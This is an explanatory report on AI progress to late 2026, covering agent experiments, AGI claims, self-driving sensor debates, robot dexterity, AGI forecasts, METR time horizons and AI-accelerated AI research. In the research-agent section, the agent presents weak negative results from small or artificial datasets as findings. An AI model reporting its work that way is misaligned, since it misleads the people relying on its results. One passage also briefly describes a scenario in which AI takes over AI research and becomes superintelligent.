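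A tougher test of reliability is to let a system run something for months. The business professor Ethan Mollick came close to running such a test in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, then read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before the business opened because he feared customers would get too little for their money. His experiment is good evidence that the model can plan a business, but it did not test whether the model can run one.

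### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of research ability so far, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus specialised chips and the web, to write a publishable paper on each question. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

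Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to sending AI-written papers to a conference anonymously. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers were clear rejections, rated 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then rejected them based on results from small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It finished with time left and more than half the money unspent.

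The agent also consulted AI reviewers dozens of times. They never recommended accepting either paper, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It had been told what was wrong but could not find a better design, which suggests that it lacked judgment rather than information.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's own harness, had almost all the same problems, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test later ones. If the original researchers accepted a model's work on a larger set of papers, that would show that this gap has closed.

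Mollick's experience with the newer Fable 5.2 suggests real but incomplete progress. The model chose its own research question, which was whether the cost of registering a company affects how many people register one. It estimated that registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the fee fell from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the resulting paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable as it was. The paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything, much as the agent in the earlier study kept adding caveats. No person had fully checked the results.

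The claims are larger in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and Anthropic has since reduced it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds, it is a major achievement, but mathematicians had settled the question and the standard of success long before, whereas the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide what evidence would be convincing.

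### Whether AGI has arrived

Several people in the industry said in September 2026 that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester. He pointed to a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which a system must complete eight of ten tasks. Forrester accepts that AGI has arrived and objects that several of the tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. Both complaints are reasonable, because a claim without a definition can't be checked and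 a test that most people would fail is a poor standard for human-level ability.

ARC Prize had the most impressive evidence for general learning but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them.

Some definitions allow an answer between yes and no to whether AGI exists. In April 2026, Todd applied a Google DeepMind scale in *Do we already have AGI?* and placed systems at "emerging" but not "competent" AGI. Mollick's standard is an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He calls it jagged because it is far better than people at some tasks and well behind them at others.

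The stricter definitions from earlier forecasts still exclude these systems. The one Grace and colleagues used requires physical work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's requires beating strong professionals in every desk job. The research failures and Astra's score of 41.4% on a test of automating office tasks suggest that these systems can't do that.

### Scaling, symbols and world models

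People who deny that AGI has arrived also disagree about whether current methods can get there. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the October 2026 Cybernews survey, about half thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but the question was different and the group was smaller, so we can't tell whether opinion has changed. The approaches had also changed by then, because developers were relying much more on trial-and-error training and harnesses.

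Marcus regards those changes as vindication. He has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and told an interviewer in November 2026 that companies have done this since late 2023 without admitting it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that make up the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

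He is right that the best systems are no longer neural networks alone, but the number of lines doesn't show how much each part contributes. As the Infobae columnist points out, the rules in an expert system contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas a harness manages permissions, tools and memory, and the model supplies the knowledge. Astra's results fit this description, because the Adapter contained no rules about the games. Astra worked out the rules and recorded them in its own compact notation, so it benefited from symbols without anyone having to write them by hand, as Lenat's team did.

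LeCun thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence at all. One of his arguments is that a model writes one token at a time and can go wrong at each. If it has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error per token, it has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one and almost no chance of writing 10,000. This argument assumes that models cannot correct themselves, but trial-and-error training rewards them for noticing and fixing mistakes, and they now solve problems that take far more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

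LeCun also estimated in 2024 that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, while a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. He concludes that machines need to learn how the world behaves from video and similar signals, and to plan with the resulting "world model". The comparison overstates the difference, because neighbouring points and successive moments in a scene are mostly alike, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason.

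His claim about world models is harder to dismiss. Astra did build working models of unfamiliar games, which shows that a system based on language can learn how a new environment behaves. But the games consist of a few coloured squares that follow exact rules, so a model can describe them completely in a line of notation, which nobody can do for a physical event like a cup slipping.

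## Robots and the return of the sensor question, 2015 to 2026

A robot has to cope with glare, dust, hidden objects and things that slip, none of which occur in a game made of coloured squares. Its designers can improve its sensors or its processing, and since about 2015 companies have disagreed about which matters more. The best evidence comes from self-driving cars, which have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Robot hands are much less advanced, and there is a stronger case than with cars that they lack a sensor.

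### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras alone. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, the company reasoned that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car with enough cameras and computing power should be able to drive too. If so, the hard part is processing, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, is an unnecessary expense. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 (Fortune, 2025).

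Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. A lidar sends out pulses of light and times the reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths has travelled about 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust better than light does.

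Lidar measures distance directly, but a car with only cameras has to calculate it from its pictures, as the Stanford Cart did. Suppose two cameras are mounted side by side, and an object 10 metres away appears 60 pixels further to the left in one picture than in the other. At 100 metres, the shift is only 6 pixels. If the program underestimates the shift by one pixel, it will put the near object at 10.2 metres and the far one at 120. A trained network can reduce this error if it has learned to use other clues, such as the usual size of a lorry.

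Waymo (2026) argues that more than 200 million miles of driving have settled the question, and calls a combination of sensors "indispensable". When the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with any of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, makes a narrower claim. TechRadar quotes him as saying that cameras alone are "very reasonable" for roughly matching human drivers or assisting them, but he thinks safety stops improving too early with weak sensors. When a branch caught in one Waymo car's wipers and covered a camera, the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

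Dolgov's concession accepts most of Tesla's argument about human drivers. The remaining dispute is over how much safer than a person a car can become without seeing more than a person does. Waymo doesn't assume that more sensors are always better. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for its sixth-generation system, while the previous generation had 29 cameras, according to 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*.

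### Glare, dust and floodwater

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated how Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs in poor visibility. The system is for private cars and still requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system either failed to detect that its cameras' view was badly degraded or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In some cases, it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

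Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The company told NHTSA that an update to the software that checks visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a new way of reading the camera signal eliminates the glare problem, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The title is suggestive, but we can't tell from it what Tesla's engineers found.

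We can't tell from nine crashes among about 2.4 million cars how dangerous the system is, because nobody has published how far it drove in glare or dust, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's records hid other crashes. The crashes involved both missing sensor data and a fault in the processing. Dust blocked the cameras' view, and no processing can recover light that never reached the lens, though radar would help. The software also didn't recognise that its view was blocked, whereas a careful driver who can't see slows down.

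In 2026 Waymo paused its service in San Antonio to make improvements that included better detection of floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Its cars already had lidar and radar, but the surface of a flooded road can look much the same whether the water is two centimetres deep or a metre, so a car has to judge the depth from what is around the water, as people do. Waymo resumed the service in September after updating its software and changing how it operates the cars.

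### The forecasts for 2020 and the services of 2026

Both companies' leaders had expected to succeed by about 2020. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined that the boy would not need one. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

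Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it operated in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a notice about a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, put their number at about 1,000, a thousandth of what Musk had predicted for 2020.

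Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while the company estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people.

The human rate of 3.77 includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it lists the official crash reports it used so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figures leave out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Remote staff also guide the cars when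 the cars meet something unfamiliar. The result is therefore strong evidence of how safely the cars drive in well-prepared areas, but much weaker evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

Tesla's driverless record is shorter. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI, gives the company's figures as 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, with no injuries. At the human rate on Waymo's streets, we would expect about 12 injury crashes in that distance, and having none by luck would be very unlikely. At Waymo's rate, we would expect two, with a 12% chance of none. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Tesla's cars are safer or less safe than Waymo's. We can also learn almost nothing from them about serious injuries, because even human drivers would average less than one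 serious-injury crash in that distance.

The comparison also makes Tesla look better than it should, because its driverless cars keep to limited areas and low speeds. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) reports that in the 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's database, the highest speed before the crash was 29 miles an hour and the median was one mile an hour. If Tesla's cars keep a similar record over 100 million miles, including motorways and bad weather, that will be good evidence that cameras are enough for a car to drive more safely than a person.

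Waymo's history suggests that sensors were not the main cause of the delay in self-driving cars. Its cars had lidar and radar from the beginning, yet development took years longer than the company's leaders expected. Their sensor data was good enough for human-level driving long before the software could handle most of what happens on a city street.

### Brooks on touch

Companies such as Tesla and Figure are building humanoids, robots shaped like people, which they hope will do any manual job a person can. Brooks, whose robots of the 1980s relied on simple sensors instead of a model of the world, thinks the companies have left out a sensor they need. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which he published in September 2025, argued that robots could not learn to use their hands skilfully from video alone. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be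 more than ten years away.

Researchers have worked on robot hands since at least 1961, when an MIT student had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. The most common robot hand in industry is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks knows of no hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industrial work.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to stretching of the skin or to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for force. In an experiment in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

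The experiment shows that touch in the fingertips makes a delicate task much easier, but she did light the match without it. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had spent a lifetime learning to handle small objects with working fingertips. A robot that has never had a sense of touch might do worse, or it might find another way with enough practice.

Brooks's more original argument is that nobody can record a touch the way people record sound, then send it to someone else and check that it feels the same. Deep learning succeeded with speech partly because engineers had already worked out how to capture it. Telephone companies needed to fit many calls on one wire, so they studied which parts of a sound listeners need. If people can understand a compressed call, the compressed signal must contain enough information. Speech-recognition systems typically cut the sound into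 pieces lasting about 25 thousandths of a second and measure the strength of different pitches in each, and the network learns from those measurements. Photography and writing similarly made records of images and language that someone far away could understand later.

Brooks also emphasises that engineers built helpful assumptions into these systems, such as convolution for images. This part of his argument is weaker, because since 2020 networks with much less built-in knowledge of images have matched convolutional ones when trained on enough pictures, so data can replace some of that engineering. His argument is stronger on the need for recordings, because the web contains billions of photographs but almost no records of touch.

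The difficulties in giving robots a sense of touch are making a skin that survives daily use and knowing what it should measure. The amount of information is not the obstacle. Measuring 17,000 points a thousand times a second would produce 17 million readings a second, and a high-definition camera already delivers about 60 million pixels a second.

Brooks writes that everyone expected language systems to need experience of the world, but that language models succeeded without it. He could be wrong about touch for a similar reason. He also co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

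### Training a robot on video and demonstrations

Figure argues that humanoids see and move enough like people to learn directly from videos of people at home, which would get around the shortage of robot data. Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Christian Hubicki, a robotics researcher whom Brooks quotes, thinks several camera angles capture details such as the positions of joints and fingers. However, those positions don't show how hard the fingers press.

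Others train robots by demonstration. An operator controls the robot remotely, often by moving a copy of it, and performs the same 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. If it records ten times a second, 200 demonstrations of 20 seconds each provide 40,000 examples.

Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and pictures, so it can recognise a towel and interpret the instruction "fold the towel". They then train it to predict the operator's next movement, such as two centimetres to the left, from the instruction and the current images. When the robot works on its own, the network produces a short series of movements, receives new images and produces the next series.

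Small mistakes can accumulate because one bad movement may leave the towel in a position that no demonstration included. Developers can reduce this problem by recording operators as they recover from mistakes.

More demonstrations won't help if they omit information the task requires. An operator may hold a paper cup gently or almost hard enough to crush it, and the pictures can look the same. A network that receives only the pictures can't learn the difference, just as the early vision programs couldn't tell a shadow from grey paper using one pixel.

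Training on web pictures and text helps robots deal with unfamiliar situations. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in situations missing from its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. The tasks were mostly picking up and moving simple objects, so the result is weak evidence about fine finger control.

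Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, agrees that learning from demonstrations works for folding towels and T-shirts. Operators can see whether they have hold of the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. But operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists or control its fingers separately, and the robot can't outperform the demonstrations. Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

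If an operator can do a task by remote control using only the robot's cameras, the task doesn't require touch. Operators can fold towels this way. For over twenty years, surgeons have also performed many operations through remote-controlled instruments, most of which gave them no sense of touch. Surgeons already know how tissue behaves, and their instruments are far more precise than a typical humanoid's hand, but their success still shows that skilled people can do some very delicate work mainly by sight. This is evidence against the broadest version of Brooks's claim.

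Researchers are also trying to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that lets a person move a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers and palm have touch sensors, and the person feels some of the forces at the joints. The device records touch along with movement, though its sensors are much cruder than skin. Brooks's argument would gain support if robots trained with such devices soon did much better at fine tasks than robots trained on the same number of demonstrations without touch.

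### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the main shortage is of robot data in general. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. For example, reading 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without sleep would take about 89,000 years. The largest set of remote-control demonstrations that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which teams had collected in under a year. At that rate, matching the model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

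Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long, and the result depends heavily on assuming that people will keep collecting data at the same rate. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that one company, Scale AI, had already collected more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of robot data in less than a year.

| Data collected each year | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
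| Always 1 year | 100,000 years |
| Always 11 years | About 9,000 years |
| 11 years at first, doubling every year | About 13 years |
| 11 years at first, growing tenfold every year | About 5 years |

In the final year of doubling, companies would need almost 50,000 robots working day and night. That would be expensive but not absurd if the robots did varied work, since another year of repeating one task, such as folding the same towel, would add very little.

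Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs hours of reading. A 20-year-old has been awake for only about 13 years but can do most manual jobs after some training. People inherit useful structure, and they learn more from each hour than current networks do. A better learning method could therefore shrink the gap without more data. Robot models also don't start from nothing, as RT-2's results show.

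Goldberg explains why the estimate leaves out videos and simulations. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat pictures. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

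He recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs with the help of conventional engineering, so that they earn money while collecting data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort packages. In four years, they collected 22 years of data while sorting over 100 million packages, about 500 an hour per machine. They drop a package a few times an hour. If that means three times, their success rate is above 99%, but they work in a fixed workplace with people available to help.

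Cars fit Goldberg's account well. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless cars have spent a combined 1,500 years or so on the road. Driving also avoids most of the physical problems of handling objects, because a car should touch only the road. This helps explain why robots can drive through San Francisco but still can't do an ordinary household's chores.

### Where sensing is a real limit

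Driving at a human level doesn't seem to need any sensor that people lack, but driving safely in dust or glare may. Folding laundry and sorting packages need little or no touch. The case for touch is strongest when the hand hides the object or the right force can't be seen, such as when finding a key in a pocket or starting a screw in a hole behind a pipe. A machine that did all manual work would probably need good touch sensors, and it would have to learn what their signals mean. Better sensors alone wouldn't fix the shortage of data that Goldberg described.

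None of this is necessary for AGI if the definition covers only mental work, as Davidson's and the Forecasting Research Institute's do. People who are blind or have no feeling in their hands can be excellent lawyers and mathematicians. Grace and colleagues' definition includes plumbing and surgery, so a machine could meet the other two definitions but fail this one for many years because of its hands.

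Mental work sometimes depends on physical work, however. A chemist learns from experiments, and an AI system that designs an experiment needs somebody to carry it out. It can ask people to run the experiment and read the results from a screen, as many senior scientists do. Relying on people would make its research slower and more expensive, but would not make the system less intelligent.

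## Forecasts in 2026 of when the difficulty will end

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to 2098. They differ partly because forecasters predicted different things, answered at different times and made different assumptions about whether anyone will slow AI down.

### The surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, which go to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each asked when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives the median answers:

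| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, which doesn't fit the popular idea that AGI is always 20 years away. The fall also suggests that researchers were slow to react to progress. Good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to name an earlier date next year should name an earlier date now. But this is weak evidence, because there were only three revisions and different people answered each time.

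For the latest round, AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 answers. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may also be overrepresented. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so they predate agents that can work for days.

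The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. The forecast is an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if AGI comes at all, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the Forecasting Research Institute's figures puts that in about 2057. This calculation is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

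The Institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, even though the Institute's definition leaves out physical work. Harder tasks therefore can't explain the difference. It may come from who answered, how the questions were worded, or the requirement that most of the panel agree.

The Cybernews survey of October 2026 used a less demanding definition of AGI. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore between 2029 and 2031. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

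### Earlier dates

As of 26 July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and a 1980s video game. The definition of general AI also requires a robot to assemble a model car. A system could pass either set of tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

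The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In August 2026, its members still expected slower progress than the scenario describes. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

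OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards this. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set a target it doesn't expect to meet on time.

| Forecaster | When | What must exist | Main condition | Date |
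|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every desk job | Happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
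| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes several tests, including robotics | None | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| OpenAI (target) | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | None | March 2028 |

An automated AI researcher could excel at improving AI but lack the knowledge to run a school, so it wouldn't necessarily be an AGI. The AI Futures Project expects AGI to follow quickly because it thinks such a system would build more general successors.

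### How METR measures a time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures or estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person. Most are software tasks, since a program can usually check whether they have been done correctly. METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is:

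P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P is the model's chance of success, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If we take the first as exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84, and the formula gives these chances of success:

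| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 167 hours | 12% |

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model may finish one in 20 minutes or take two days. The 50% success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of each task that the model completes. The model might succeed every time on half of the 16-hour tasks and never on the rest, or on half of its attempts at each.

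METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 31 tasks, luck alone will typically shift its score by about nine percentage points. With the curve above, scoring 59% instead of 50% on 16-hour tasks would raise the horizon from 16 hours to about 25. METR's calculation also uses shorter tasks, but they don't help much to locate the 50% point when a model succeeds at nearly all of them. Measuring longer horizons accurately would require many more long tasks, each of which takes a skilled person days or weeks.

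### From 16 hours to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. To grow from 16 hours to 167, the horizon must double about 3.4 times. Several estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months, while the average from 2019 to 2025 was about seven. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 167 hours about 14 months after March 2026, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 24 months, until March 2028.

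Neither date is a forecast for AGI, because a worker who fails at half of all month-long projects is much less useful than one who nearly always succeeds. Requiring 80% success moves the dates to early 2028 and mid-2029, since the horizon then has to grow from 3.1 hours to 167 hours, or almost six doublings. An 80% success rate would still be poor for most jobs.

The tasks also differ from most work in having clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Someone who runs a department for a month has to decide what needs doing, learn from what goes wrong and deal with people who disagree. We don't know how well a model with a 167-hour horizon on software tasks would handle such work. The calculation also starts from a measurement that is a lower bound, and it assumes that the trend continues.

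The Institute's panel expected the trend to slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching eight hours by 2030 would take 2.4 doublings, or one every 18 to 23 months. Superforecasters expected a model to reach eight hours by 2028, and the public expected this by 2037.

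### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who give early dates and those who give late ones disagree mainly about whether AI speeds up AI research. If it does, each model helps build the next one sooner, and dates based on the old rate of progress are too late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most of this research within a few years, but calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary.

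The companies have published their own measures. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days, though people had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no improvement.

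Outsiders could not easily check such claims until METR investigated Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

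METR based this estimate mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that other companies' models might be better tuned to the benchmarks.

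In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which were new to outsiders, rule out that reading. The scores make the acceleration more believable, but nobody outside the company can test those models.

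METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster than before. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in real work, and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

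The report is also hard to verify because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. That may be true, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress would impress investors. Still, METR took no payment for the work, and its report is better evidence than a company's own announcement.

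### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected to the small sample and question wording, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

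Even if the employees were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, unchanged. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 54%, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the project would still go only twice as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would have to take over the remaining half, or choose better experiments so that the researchers need fewer.

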